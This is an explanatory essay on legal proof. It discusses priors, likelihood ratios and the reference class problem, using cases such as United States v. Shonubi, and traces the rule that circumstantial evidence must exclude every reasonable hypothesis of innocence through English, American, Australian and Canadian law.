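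A probabilist can accept most of this. Christian Hennig, commenting under Laudan's post, suggested that the presumption might require only a high posterior probability for conviction, without constraining the prior. In *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court* (2024), Meester and Stevens also deny that the prior conflicts with the presumption. They think attempts to put a number on the prior generally fail, but that nobody can reason about guilt without a prior.

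Laudan explains what jurors should ignore, but they must still decide whether the remaining evidence proves guilt. A juror who considers how many other people could have committed the crime is using a prior, even if she doesn't know the term.

Dahlman and Kolflaath doubt that one can separate the prior from legal norms so neatly. They argue that nobody interested only in the facts would treat everyone in the Netherlands as a possible culprit and rule out everyone outside it. A court that does so is choosing how much to protect the defendant. This is a good objection to priors based on national borders, but it applies much less to a prior based on how many people could have reached the park in time.

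### Ranges of priors and likelihood ratios alone

If nobody can justify a single prior, a court could try to do without one. A likelihood ratio test, which Kaplow (2013) traces to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, accepts a hypothesis when the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value. Applied to a whole case, this rule would require every prosecutor to present evidence of the same minimum strength. But requiring a ratio of about 1,900 gives the same verdicts as starting from a prior of 1 in 100 and convicting when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95. Leaving out the prior therefore doesn't avoid the problem of the 8,500 matching people.

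The trial of John Puckett shows what a likelihood ratio leaves open. In 2008, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, police searching a database of 338,000 DNA profiles found that his matched traces from a rape in 1972. An expert said that about one white man in 1.1 million would have such a profile, and there was little other evidence. If 100,000 men could have committed the crime, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 million makes the probability that Puckett left the traces about 0.92. If a million could have, it is about 0.52. (These figures leave out the other men in the database, whom the search ruled out. Taking them into account would make the match somewhat stronger.)

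Mackor and Prakken (2025) add that if an expert's hypotheses leave out a possibility, such as the burglar in the theatre case, the expert must make very clear that the court can conclude nothing about the posterior probability of those hypotheses.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, leave the prior to the court and suggest how it might choose one. If the police found a burglary suspect 500 metres from the scene soon afterwards, with no alibi, a judge might start from a prior of 1 in 100. If the police had found him only by searching a national database, she should start much lower. Judges who disagree about the figure can try a range, and strong DNA evidence may lead to the same verdict whether the prior odds are 1 to 2 or 1 to 1,000,000.

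Reaching a probability of 0.95 from the lower end of that range requires a likelihood ratio of 19 million, and few cases without DNA have evidence that strong. Bozza and colleagues say that if the verdict changes depending on which prior in the range is used, that casts doubt on the case. This rule is reasonable if all the priors in the range are plausible, but with a wide enough range, almost any defendant would go free.

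### Whether explanatory theories avoid the problem

Allen and Pardo do not ask jurors for a prior, and rely on their criminal rule to protect the defendant. But one of their criteria is how well an explanation fits what people already know about the world, which may bring in an unstated prior.

David Hume's argument about miracles, which Posner discusses, is a simple example of choosing between explanations by how probable each was beforehand. If a witness reports a miracle, a real miracle would explain the report, but so would a lie or a mistake. Hume preferred the ordinary explanation because people lie and make mistakes more often than the laws of nature fail.

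The same difficulty arises in the theatre case. The prosecution's explanation is just as coherent, and accounts for the paint, the usher's sighting and the cash just as well, whether ten people had keys or a hundred. If the extra ninety key-holders make no difference, the theory ignores something that should matter. If they make Dana's guilt fit less well with what the jury knows, the number of possible culprits has the same role as in Lindley's prior.

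Defenders of the theory could reply that jurors need only recognise that many other people had keys, without turning this into a probability. That helps when nobody knows the number, but it also makes disagreements harder to see. A juror who thinks stagehands often steal will find the prosecution's explanation more natural than one who does not, and neither may realise why they disagree. Bozza and colleagues consider this kind of "unstated subjectivity" the real danger in legal fact-finding.

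Posner tries to separate beliefs about who should win from common sense, such as the belief that witnesses often shade their evidence to look good. Jurors need common sense to understand a trial. But the belief that most defendants are guilty is also something people know about the world, and it makes almost any prosecution explanation fit better. Jurors who reason as Allen and Pardo describe would also have to set it aside, as Laudan recommends.

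## The reference class problem in court

A prior based on the number of possible culprits depends on whether a court counts the people in a street, a village or a city. Most other statistics about people raise the same problem, because everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not show which group to use. The group that supplies the statistic is called the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may belong to several equally narrow classes.

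*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. To show that the spill caused it, she tries to prove that it doubled her risk. A low background risk would help her case, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company compares her with women who smoke, as she does. Suppose her risk after the spill was 10 in 1,000. If the background risk was 3 in 1,000, her risk more than tripled, but if it was 8 in 1,000, her risk rose by only a quarter. Defining the class by everything known about her doesn't help, because it would contain nobody else.

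### United States v. Shonubi

On 10 December 1991, a customs inspector at JFK Airport in New York questioned Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian living in New Jersey who had flown in from Lagos. Shonubi had swallowed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist weighed the heroin in four randomly chosen balloons and estimated the total at 427.4 grams. A jury convicted Shonubi of importing it.

*United States v. Shonubi* (Cardamone, 1993), the first appeal judgment, describes the evidence of earlier trips. Shonubi's passport recorded five journeys, but his work records showed absences for eight, which suggested a second passport. He earned $12,000 a year collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge, and eight tickets would have cost at least $7,200.

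The federal sentencing guidelines based the punishment largely on the weight of the drugs, and they counted drugs from related trips even if prosecutors had not charged those trips. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had smuggled heroin eight times, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The range for the last trip alone would have been 78 to 97 months.

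The appeal judges agreed that he had brought heroin on every trip, but found no proof that he had carried 427.4 grams each time. They sent the case back and asked for "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

Weinstein then held a long hearing on statistics. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the second appeal judgment, summarises it. The government's expert, David Boyum, had data on 117 other Nigerians caught at JFK over the same period with heroin they had swallowed. They carried an average of 432.1 grams. Boyum programmed a computer to pick seven of these loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded that there was a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his seven earlier trips.

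The defence expert was Michael Finkelstein, who had proposed the palm-print table with Fairley twenty-five years earlier. He objected that smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, and that officers may be more likely to catch those with larger loads. If so, the 117 would mostly be experienced smugglers and would be a poor guide to Shonubi's first trips. Nobody could check this because the data did not include how many trips each person had made. Boyum's method also took the seven loads from different people. If Shonubi habitually carried little, all seven of his loads would have been small, so the real uncertainty was greater than the simulation showed.

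Weinstein had also appointed his own experts. One of them, David Schum, who had worked on the Sacco and Vanzetti case, put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, imagined swallowing them, and decided that a smuggler would need to learn how to do it. The panel assumed that Shonubi began with the smallest load among the 117 and worked up to 427.4 grams, either steadily or more slowly.

| Estimate | Heroin on all eight trips |
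|---|---|
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419.2 g |
| Boyum's simulation, plus the last load | 75% probability of more than 3,140 g |
| Court's experts, steady increase | 1,930 g |
| Court's experts, slower increase | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's own estimate, on the civil standard | 2,110 g |

Weinstein settled on a range of 1,000 to 3,000 grams. This put Shonubi in a lower band than before, but the first appeal had also required an increase because he lied at his trial, and the sentence was again 151 months.

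The estimates differ by a factor of more than two, and the choice between them affected the sentence. The first two fall in the guidelines' band for 3,000 grams and above, and the other three fall in the lower band that Weinstein used. All five exceed 1,000 grams, the bottom of that lower band. The total would be below that only if Shonubi's earlier loads averaged less than 82 grams, under a fifth of what he carried on the last trip. The Encyclopedia reports later statistical analyses, which found that the case for a total above 3,000 grams depended too much on a few unusual loads, but that even the reading most favourable to Shonubi gave more than 1,000 grams.

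### The demand for specific evidence

The appeal court also rejected the new sentence. Newman explained that specific evidence meant evidence of what Shonubi himself had done. The records of 117 other people "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but they were not about him. The court ordered a sentence based on the last trip alone.

Weinstein had objected that the 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, based on four of the 103 balloons. Newman replied that Shonubi had not challenged it, and that the balloons were at least his own. Finkelstein had offered a better reason for distinguishing this estimate from the one based on the 117 smugglers. The chemist had selected the balloons at random, but the smugglers were those officers had happened to catch, and whatever led to their arrest might also be related to how much they carried.

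In the final *United States v. Shonubi* ruling, Weinstein (1997) imposed 97 months as instructed. He thought the shorter sentence was just but the appeal court's reasoning was wrong. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less probable, and the rules do not require "specific" evidence. He compared the appeal court's requirement for such evidence to the practice of earlier centuries, when courts often limited the weight of evidence by its type. He thought the appeal court could instead have held that the evidence did not rationally support his estimate, but that this would have been hard to justify.

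Weinstein accepted that, for policy reasons, a rule of evidence can make it harder to punish someone, but wrote that the appeal court had not relied on any such policy. This seems unfair to Newman, who had given a policy reason. The guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as a conviction would, so the court wanted better evidence of it. This reason for protecting defendants would apply even if the 117 smugglers were a perfect reference class, so the appeal court's judgment does not establish that the statistics were inaccurate.

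### Allen and Pardo's argument

*Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001) used the Shonubi case to raise the reference class problem. Shonubi was a heroin smuggler at JFK, but he was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors who fly home from abroad presumably carry no heroin, so that class would suggest a total close to zero for his earlier trips. Nobody would use that class, but the two groups' averages alone do not explain why smugglers are the better comparison.

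Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, argued that the reference class problem undermines attempts to put a number on the value of single items of evidence. Their examples were carpet fibres, infidelity, DNA matches and character evidence against a witness. The likelihood ratio for an item depends on how often it would turn up if the hypothesis were false, and this frequency varies with the group used to estimate it. They concluded that formal models are of limited use in explaining the value of evidence.

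The paint on Dana's sleeve shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the earlier figure, a one in a hundred chance of finding paint there if Dana is innocent, came from checking the sleeves of innocent stagehands on similar evenings, and that two other groups gave different figures.

| Group | Share with paint on a sleeve | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Dana took the box |
|---|---|---|---|
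| Everyone in the building | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 0.99 |
| Stagehands on duty | 1 in 100 | 90 | 0.91 |
| People who used the corridor | 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.50 |

Dana belongs to all three groups. According to this argument, if no fact about the world makes one of them the correct group, the likelihood ratio is an arbitrary measure of the strength of the paint evidence.

Some of this disagreement disappears when the calculation includes the other evidence. A juror who uses the bottom row is relying on the usher's sighting, and multiplying its likelihood ratio of 10 by 9 gives 90, the same as for stagehands. The top row leaves out the fact that she is a stagehand. But a juror could also consider stagehands in loose jackets, or stagehands in a hurry, who might brush against door frames more often. Nobody has counted these groups, so somebody has to decide how narrow the reference class should be.

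A reply, *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), concedes that such problems are everywhere, but denies that analysts assume there is one correct class they can select without judgement. A witness can choose a class for the jury to use, and DNA experts often report several. In *Darling v. State*, a Florida murder case that the Encyclopedia describes, the expert gave separate match probabilities for African Americans, Caucasians and Hispanics, because the killer might have belonged to any of these groups.

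A California appeal court was less willing to accept such figures in *People v. Pizarro* (2003). An analyst had testified that about one unrelated Hispanic person in 250,000 would share the defendant's profile. The court objected that nobody knew the killer's race, and it rejected figures for other groups too. It was right that the defendant's own ethnicity does not determine the class, because the statistic concerns other people who might have left the traces. But without any figure, the jury cannot judge how strong the match is as evidence.

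Using the class most favourable to the defendant can also go too far. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a DNA profile is found in 1 in 10 people in group A and 1 in 100 million in group B. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that an alternative culprit came from group A, the average match probability is about 1 in 1,000. That is a sensible compromise, but the 1 in 100 figure comes from a judgement about the case, not from a DNA database.

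Treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies may not avoid the problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects versions of the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a probability a degree of belief must still decide which facts about the patient to base it on.

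### Cheng's comparison of models

Cheng treats the choice of a reference class as a choice between statistical models. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real curve in the data. A very wavy line can pass close to every point, but partly by following random variation, so it will predict the next group's grades badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. A reference class that is too broad leaves out useful information, as the straight line does, while one that is too narrow overfits, because its average depends on chance variation in a few cases.

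Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity. A common one is the Akaike Information Criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability (or probability density) of the data under the model when those quantities are set to their best-fitting values. The model with the lower score is better. If a model predicts each smuggler's load from the average of a group, with errors that follow a bell curve, splitting the 117 smugglers into two groups adds one to k, so the split improves the score only if it reduces the average squared error by more than about 1.7%. Splitting by route would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced that error by 10%, but splitting by day job would not be if it reduced the error by 1%.

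Cheng argues that courts only have to decide which side's proposed reference class is better. They don't need to find the best class of all, and he doesn't claim that anyone can. Comparing the two classes makes the choice less arbitrary, and a party who proposes toll collectors as the class should lose.

The method works less well when both proposals are poor, a weakness it shares with choosing the better of two explanations. The score also depends on the data, so if officers mostly caught experienced smugglers, a model can fit the 117 loads perfectly and still overestimate what a beginner carried. A party with a good statistician could try hundreds of classes and offer only one that fits well and favours its case, so the other side should ask how many the expert tried. Courts also sometimes have more than two proposals to compare. In *Vuyanich v. Republic National Bank*, a discrimination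 case, nine experts offered various analyses and the opinion ran to 127 pages.

### Franklin's relevant features

The mathematician Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thinks Cheng's approach is workable but prefers a simpler one. He counts a feature as relevant if it is correlated with what the court wants to know. The number of bathrooms in a house is relevant to its price, while the street number normally isn't. The right reference class contains the cases that share all the features known to be relevant. For Shonubi, that class was Nigerian drug smugglers who passed through JFK in that period. There was no evidence that being a toll collector was relevant.

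People can learn from data or from general knowledge that a feature is relevant. Franklin accepts that general knowledge can be wrong, and wants lawyers to test it by cross-examination. So his rule still requires judgement, but it gives the two sides a definite question to argue about.

The class must also be large enough. In one of Franklin's examples, a video shows 18 of 20 cars going through a red light, which suggests a 90% chance that the defendant's car did. With so few cars, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 70% to 97%. With 180 cars out of 200, it would run from about 85% to 93%.

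If the ideal class is too small or empty, Franklin falls back on wider classes, which may conflict. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are. Jones is a Texan philosopher, and nobody has counted Texan philosophers. If there are only a few, all or none of them could be millionaires without noticeably changing either percentage. Franklin calls this problem unsolved, but Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes the common view that no conclusion can follow in such cases.

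Franklin also questions Cheng's preference for models with few adjustable quantities. Some successful methods use many but avoid overfitting by averaging nearby data points. A more direct test is to leave out one case at a time and see how well the model predicts it from the others. Courts could use this test for reference classes if they have enough cases with known outcomes.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that such testing works well for predictions about many people. If two models disagree about a large group, researchers can use the disagreement to show that at least one model is wrong and improve it. For a single person, two equally well-supported models may still give incompatible probabilities. The court sentencing Shonubi had to make an estimate about one man, and it could not check that estimate because nobody would ever learn what he had carried on his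 earlier trips.

A class can also be informative but unfair. According to the Encyclopedia, Dahlman proposes asking whether a class is homogeneous, whether its statistics are robust, and whether using it puts the people in it at an unfair disadvantage. Shonubi's nationality may have helped to predict his loads, but using it meant sentencing him partly by what other Nigerians had done. Risk scores raise a related problem. A score is calibrated within a group if it matches the rate at which members reoffend, so that 60% of those who score 60% go on to do so. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that a calibrated score can still mean different things for people from different groups, because each person belongs to many groups. For example, a score can be calibrated for men and for women but not for young men.

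### Whether comparing explanations avoids the problem

Pardo and Allen cite the limits of mathematical models to argue that courts should judge evidence by what explains it. A court that did this would not have to calculate an average for any group, but would still have to decide which explanations are plausible.

One explanation in Shonubi's case is that he carried a full load every time, because drug cartels do not pay to fly couriers with partial loads. The Encyclopedia cites reports that cartels made couriers practise swallowing balloons weeks before a first trip. Another explanation is that he started small and carried more as he gained money and experience. The first explanation assumes that he worked for a cartel. But Shonubi had told an agent that he owned the heroin and had bought it from a man on the street, and Weinstein believed that he owned it. If he was working for himself,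 how cartels use their couriers may be weak evidence of how much he carried. The court would have to decide which kind of smuggler to compare him with, so the reference class problem arises even without numbers.

The florist's claim about her cold room also raises the reference class problem. The manufacturer's warning that valves of this type sometimes slip makes the engineer's explanation more plausible. The florist could answer that recently serviced valves hardly ever slip, and the engineer could reply that old ones often do. If the valve was both old and recently serviced, the jury faces the same kind of conflict as with the Texan philosopher.

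Looking for an explanation has the practical advantage of directing attention to causes. Asking why a smuggler's load might grow leads to questions about his money, his suppliers and how much he could swallow. The answers might make one generalisation clearly more suitable than another. Similarly, a fresh scratch on the florist's valve might show that someone turned it by hand. A probabilist would use the same evidence to narrow the reference class or revise the likelihood ratio. Without such evidence, jurors who compare explanations must still rely on a generalisation about some group, and they may not notice that they have chosen one.

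## Excluding every reasonable hypothesis of innocence

Jurors who compare explanations in a criminal trial must decide when an innocent explanation is good enough to prevent a conviction. Under a traditional common-law rule, they may convict on circumstantial evidence only if it excludes every reasonable hypothesis of innocence. Circumstantial evidence is evidence from which jurors have to infer a disputed fact. For example, a witness who says it was raining gives direct evidence of rain, while a witness who saw somebody come indoors with a dripping umbrella gives circumstantial evidence of it. The case against Dana is circumstantial because nobody saw her take the cash box.

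### From Hodge's Case to Peacock

Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Hodge's Case*, an English murder trial of 1838. Somebody had robbed and killed a woman on her way home from market, and no single piece of evidence was enough to raise a presumption of guilt. The judge, Baron Alderson, told the jurors that the circumstances had to be consistent with the prisoner's guilt and inconsistent with any other rational conclusion.

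His reason was that the mind may "take a pleasure in adapting circumstances to one another" and may strain them a little to make them fit. The coherence-based reasoning that Dan Simon and others found in mock jurors is a similar danger.

In Massachusetts, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw gave a similar direction in *Commonwealth v. Webster* (1850), the trial of a Harvard chemistry professor for murder. He told the jury that the circumstances together had to establish to a moral certainty that Webster, and nobody else, had committed the crime. A strong probability based on the doctrine of chances was not enough. Ross explains that "moral certainty" described proof of everyday matters, where some chance of error always remains, and referred to the conscience of the person judging.

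The High Court of Australia applied the rule in *Peacock v The King* (1911), another murder case. Peacock had some of the missing woman's jewellery, and the ashes of a fire he had lit at his farm contained articles that might have come from her clothes. Justice O'Connor limited the rule in words that Australian courts still quote. He said that an inference of innocence must rest on more than conjecture, and that a bare possibility of innocence should not prevent a conviction.

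### Courts that do not require a special direction

The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *McGreevy v DPP* (1973), an appeal from Northern Ireland. A jury had convicted William McGreevy of killing Margaret Magee. He argued that the judge should have given Alderson's direction as well as explaining reasonable doubt. The Lords dismissed the appeal. Lord Morris regarded requiring that direction as a new rule. It would apply only when the evidence that the accused committed the act was entirely circumstantial, so judges would have to decide in every case which evidence was direct.

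In some cases, English judges still have to warn juries about the dangers of inference. In *Kelly v Regina* (2015), the Court of Appeal said that jurors may speculate instead of drawing an inference they are sure of, and that they may neglect evidence that points away from guilt. The court repeated this in *R v Cooper* (2022) and said that no particular form of words was necessary. But it quashed the conviction in *R v Pemberton* because the jury had needed some direction about drawing inferences. Police had found the defendant at a property full of cannabis plants, and he said he had let it to other people.

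American federal courts follow the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Holland v. United States* (1954), a tax case. The government calculated that a couple's wealth had grown by $32,000 in 1948, but they had reported only $10,211 of taxable income. The couple answered that the government had overlooked $104,000 in cash they had saved before 1933. If they had been spending old savings, the growth in their other assets was not income. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury that the evidence had to exclude every reasonable hypothesis except guilt, and the Supreme Court agreed. It held that if a judge has properly explained reasonable doubt, the extra instruction is "confusing and incorrect". Direct testimony can mislead just as circumstantial evidence can, and jurors have to weigh probabilities with both.

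The Court kept the idea behind the rule, however. It said that in such tax cases the strength of the government's proof depended on refuting the taxpayer's reasonable explanations, and that investigators should follow up leads that could be checked.

Lower courts have relied on *Holland* mostly for its rejection of the formula. In *United States v. Thomas*, there was marked money in the defendant's official cash drawer, and he said somebody else must have put it there. He argued that the evidence had to exclude every reasonable hypothesis except guilt, and the court replied that this was not the Supreme Court's rule.

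Florida dropped the instruction for jurors in 1981, but its appeal judges kept using a special standard to review convictions based wholly on circumstantial evidence. The Florida Supreme Court's *Bush v. State* (2020) abolished that standard too, bringing Florida into line with all federal courts and most states. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Supreme Court Changes Law Again to Further Diminish Legal Protections* (2020), Justice Labarga sharply criticised the decision in his dissent. The standard could affect the result of an appeal. In 2019 a lower court used it to reverse John Garcia's murder conviction and order an acquittal, but after *State of Florida v. John Garcia* (2022) that court had to reconsider the case without it.

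Louisiana's *Circumstantial evidence* statute still contains the rule. Even after a court assumes every fact that the prosecution's evidence tends to prove, the evidence "must exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence" for a conviction. Most of the United States has dropped the rule, and a 2024 commentary by Law360 Canada describes it as having fallen by the wayside there.

### Australia and Canada

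Australian courts have kept the rule, but in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990) the High Court held that judges need not give the direction in every case, though it treated the direction as customary and often helpful. The court also held that the prosecution must prove a circumstance beyond reasonable doubt only if it is an indispensable step in the reasoning. Lawyers compare such steps to the links of a chain, and other circumstances to the strands of a cable, which may hold even if one strand breaks. If Dana could have entered the office only with a key, her having one is a link, while the paint and the cash are strands.

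Canadian judges once had to give Alderson's direction. Some courts and academics later declared the rule dead, but Berger disputed this in *The Rule in Hodge's Case*. In *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that no special wording is compulsory, but recommended some warning. It also adopted Berger's distinction between a direction on reasonable doubt, which explains how sure jurors must be, and a direction on circumstantial evidence, which warns them about a way of reasoning that can make them too sure. This distinction is a good answer to the complaint in *Holland* that the extra instruction only confuses, because a juror who has unconsciously filled a gap in the evidence may honestly feel no doubt.

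| Jurisdiction | Present position |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | No special wording required, but a jury may need guidance on inferences |
| US federal courts | No special instruction required |
| Florida | No special instruction since 1981, and no special standard on appeal since 2020 |
| Louisiana | A statute requires the evidence to exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence |
| Australia | Judges customarily give the direction, and appeal courts apply the rule |
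| Canada | No set wording, but appeal judges ask whether guilt could be the only reasonable conclusion |

### What makes a hypothesis reasonable

Villaroman had taken his laptop to a repair shop, where a technician found child pornography on it. He admitted that the laptop was his, so the main dispute was whether he knew about the files. The trial judge convicted him, but the Alberta Court of Appeal acquitted him because it thought the judge had ignored innocent explanations that could arise from a lack of evidence.

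The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that an innocent explanation need not rest on proven facts, since that would require the accused to prove something. A gap in the prosecution's evidence can be enough to support one, though the prosecution cannot use a gap to prove its own case. The explanation must still be reasonable in the light of logic and experience, and the prosecution does not have to refute every conjecture. The court's example was a person who sees a wet road and concludes that it has rained, then notices that the pavements are dry and hears what might be a street-cleaning machine. Nobody has proved that a machine cleaned the road, but the possibility is reasonable.

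On the facts, the court restored the finding of guilt and sent the case back for a decision on the police search. The laptop's only user account was in Villaroman's name, and somebody had installed a file-sharing program on the day the account was created. The prosecution's evidence about who had used the laptop had gaps, and the court accepted that another judge might not have convicted him. It admitted that it could not describe the line between a plausible theory and speculation any more clearly. Jurors therefore know from the rule what to look for, but two careful jurors can apply it to the same evidence and disagree.

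Whether an explanation is reasonable can depend on other evidence. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Youssef* (2018), the defendant's DNA was on one item connected to a bank robbery and on another connected to the getaway car. An innocent man might have touched one of them earlier, but he would have needed an explanation for both. The court held that the trial judge could reasonably find that the evidence as a whole excluded the alternatives to guilt.

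A defendant's own testimony can also count against an explanation. In *R v Baden-Clay* (2016), a Queensland appeal court reduced a murder conviction to manslaughter because the defendant might have killed his wife unintentionally during a struggle. Australia's High Court restored the murder conviction. Baden-Clay had testified that he had nothing to do with her death, which contradicted the explanation the appeal court had relied on. Counting testimony against an explanation in this way prevents a court from inventing a defence that the defendant denies. But a man who had killed his wife by accident might also lie about being there, so his denial alone does not make an accident much less likely.

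### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to inference to the best explanation because the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". Suppose the only evidence against Dana is that she repaid her debt in cash and that the usher saw somebody of her height in the corridor. She says she was at home, but a neighbour saw her go out. The prosecution's account is thin and Dana's is probably false, so a jury that just chose the better one would convict her. This is a real risk, since in the experiments that Hastie reviewed, a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story.

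Allen and Pardo's criminal rule avoids this result because it requires both a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence. These conditions closely match the two halves of Alderson's direction. If the thin account of Dana's guilt isn't plausible, she is acquitted however bad her alibi is.

But the rule also supports Kolflaath's and Ho's doubts that criminal proof is comparative. Relative plausibility, as Ho describes it, compares a hypothesis with specific rivals rather than with its negation. Under the criminal rule, jurors must decide whether the explanations of guilt and innocence are each plausible, but they need not rank them. They must acquit if both are plausible or if neither is.

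Allen and Pardo could answer that jurors judge how plausible each explanation is by comparing it with the others. The explanation that Dana went to fetch a ladder seems believable until the jury sees how much better theft explains the cash. People probably do reason this way, but that makes comparison a method for judging plausibility, not the standard of proof itself.

Tuzet (2019), in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof*, offers a different defence. He treats abduction as only one component of inference to the best explanation, and thinks Allen and Pardo's theory fits the latter better. Fact-finders must then ask whether the best explanation meets the relevant standard of proof. In the example, the prosecution's account is the better explanation but does not meet that standard.

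Tuzet's reply solves the problem of the bad lot but weakens the claim that comparison explains legal proof. An explanation can be better than all its known rivals and still fail, so something other than its rank must determine whether it passes. If that is the absence of any plausible innocent explanation, the verdict depends on what "plausible" means.

### Adding up the innocent explanations

Probabilists can give the rule a more definite meaning. On their reading, the evidence excludes innocence when the probability that any innocent hypothesis is true is low enough. It is not enough for each hypothesis to be improbable on its own.

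The theatre with a hundred key-holders shows the difference. Even with the paint evidence, Dana is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. But each of the other ninety-nine has only about a half per cent chance of being the thief, so Dana is ninety times as likely to be the thief as any one of them.

Somebody who prefers to compare explanations could treat "one of the others did it" as a single explanation, which is plainly plausible. That works well here, but innocent explanations sometimes have little in common. Suppose that, after other evidence in the case, a juror gives these probabilities to the ways in which Dana could be innocent:

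| Innocent explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| A colleague used another key | 0.04 |
| A burglar picked the lock | 0.03 |
| A former employee had copied a key | 0.03 |
| The manager took the money and faked a theft | 0.03 |
| Somebody packed the box with the stage props by mistake | 0.02 |
| Any of these | 0.15 |

At most one of these hypotheses can be true, so their probabilities can be added. None is higher than one in twenty-five, and a juror who considered them separately might call each far-fetched and convict. But together they leave about a one in seven chance that Dana is innocent, which most people would consider too high for a conviction.

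The probabilist reading, in which jurors weigh all the innocent explanations together, seems right on this point. A defendant should not be worse off because she could be innocent in five different ways instead of one. The words "every reasonable hypothesis" seem to invite jurors to take the explanations one by one, but a passage that the Canadian court quoted from the Australian case *Martin v Osborne* (1936) suggests the probabilist reading. It requires a probability of guilt so high that "the contrary cannot reasonably be supposed", and the contrary of guilt is innocence in any form.

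If jurors add up the probabilities, a defence lawyer also can't create doubt just by listing many far-fetched explanations. Fifty explanations, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, add up to only half of one per cent. But a juror has little basis for the figures in the table, and doubling each of them would raise the chance that Dana is innocent from 0.15 to 0.30.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

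The total in the table assumes the list is complete, but the true explanation may be an unconceived alternative. A direction to exclude every reasonable hypothesis helps jurors little with this, because they cannot test an explanation they have not thought of.

Hylke Jellema argues that explanations nobody has thought of can create reasonable doubt. The mere possibility of such an explanation cannot be enough, because it exists in every case and would prevent every conviction. In his view, guilt is not proved if fact-finders have good reason to believe that there is a plausible alternative that nobody has put forward.

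Such reasons can come from how the investigation went. If detectives questioned all hundred key-holders, checked the lock for scratches and searched among the stage props, their failure to find a good innocent explanation is strong evidence that there isn't one. That failure is very weak evidence if they stopped looking after they found paint on Dana's sleeve. An account of guilt that leaves several odd facts unexplained is also a reason for suspicion, since it may be wrong even if nobody can suggest a better one.

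This improves on Allen and Pardo's criminal rule if "no plausible explanation of innocence" covers only explanations that somebody has proposed. It also fits Canadian law. The Supreme Court of Canada wrote that a reasonable doubt is not a factual conclusion that needs support in the evidence. A juror may therefore doubt Dana's guilt without being able to name another thief.

A probabilist would add a row to the table for "something else". When the other rows are small, that row may decide the verdict. Suppose the known innocent explanations total 0.03. If the unknown ones add 0.01, the probability that Dana is innocent is 0.04, and a court that required a 0.95 probability of guilt would convict her. If they add 0.05, the probability is 0.08 and the court would acquit her. The state of the investigation would help a juror decide whether the figure for unknown explanations should be high or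 low, but could hardly show that it was 0.01 rather than 0.05.

### Relevant alternatives

*Legal Epistemology* (Gardiner 2019), a survey of the field, discusses whether standards of proof are degrees of belief, statistical likelihoods or something that numbers do not capture. Georgi Gardiner's own account is of the last kind. It draws on a theory of knowledge in which a person can know something without ruling out every way of being wrong. For example, a visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra without checking that it isn't a cleverly painted mule, as long as there is no reason to take that possibility seriously.

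At trial, the theory requires the evidence to rule out the relevant alternatives to the claim, and a higher standard of proof makes more remote alternatives relevant. The theatre might win its civil claim even if a colleague could have borrowed Dana's jacket, but a prosecutor would have to rule out that possibility. Neither would have to rule out a far-fetched alternative, such as a stranger having trained a monkey to pick locks. This resembles the distinction Canadian law draws between a plausible theory and speculation, and it explains why jurors may ignore an alternative they cannot disprove.

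The theory also explains why some statistics seem insufficient for a conviction. In a standard example, ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard while one stands aside, and the only recording is too blurred to show faces. Prosecutors pick a prisoner at random and charge him. The probability that he took part is 0.99, which is higher than in many ordinary trials. But he may be the one who stood aside, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes him from the others. On Gardiner's approach the court should acquit him, and Chief Justice Shaw would probably have agreed, given what he told the jury about the doctrine of chances.

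A probabilist who convicts at 0.95 must either accept a conviction here or require something besides a high probability. Raising the threshold to 0.99 or more doesn't help, because the example also works with a thousand or ten thousand prisoners.

Dana's five innocent explanations are a problem for Gardiner's approach. If jurors may dismiss each one as too remote to be relevant, they will convict her despite a one in seven chance that she is innocent. If they may not, whether an explanation is too remote must depend partly on how likely all five are together, which is hard to judge without thinking about probability.

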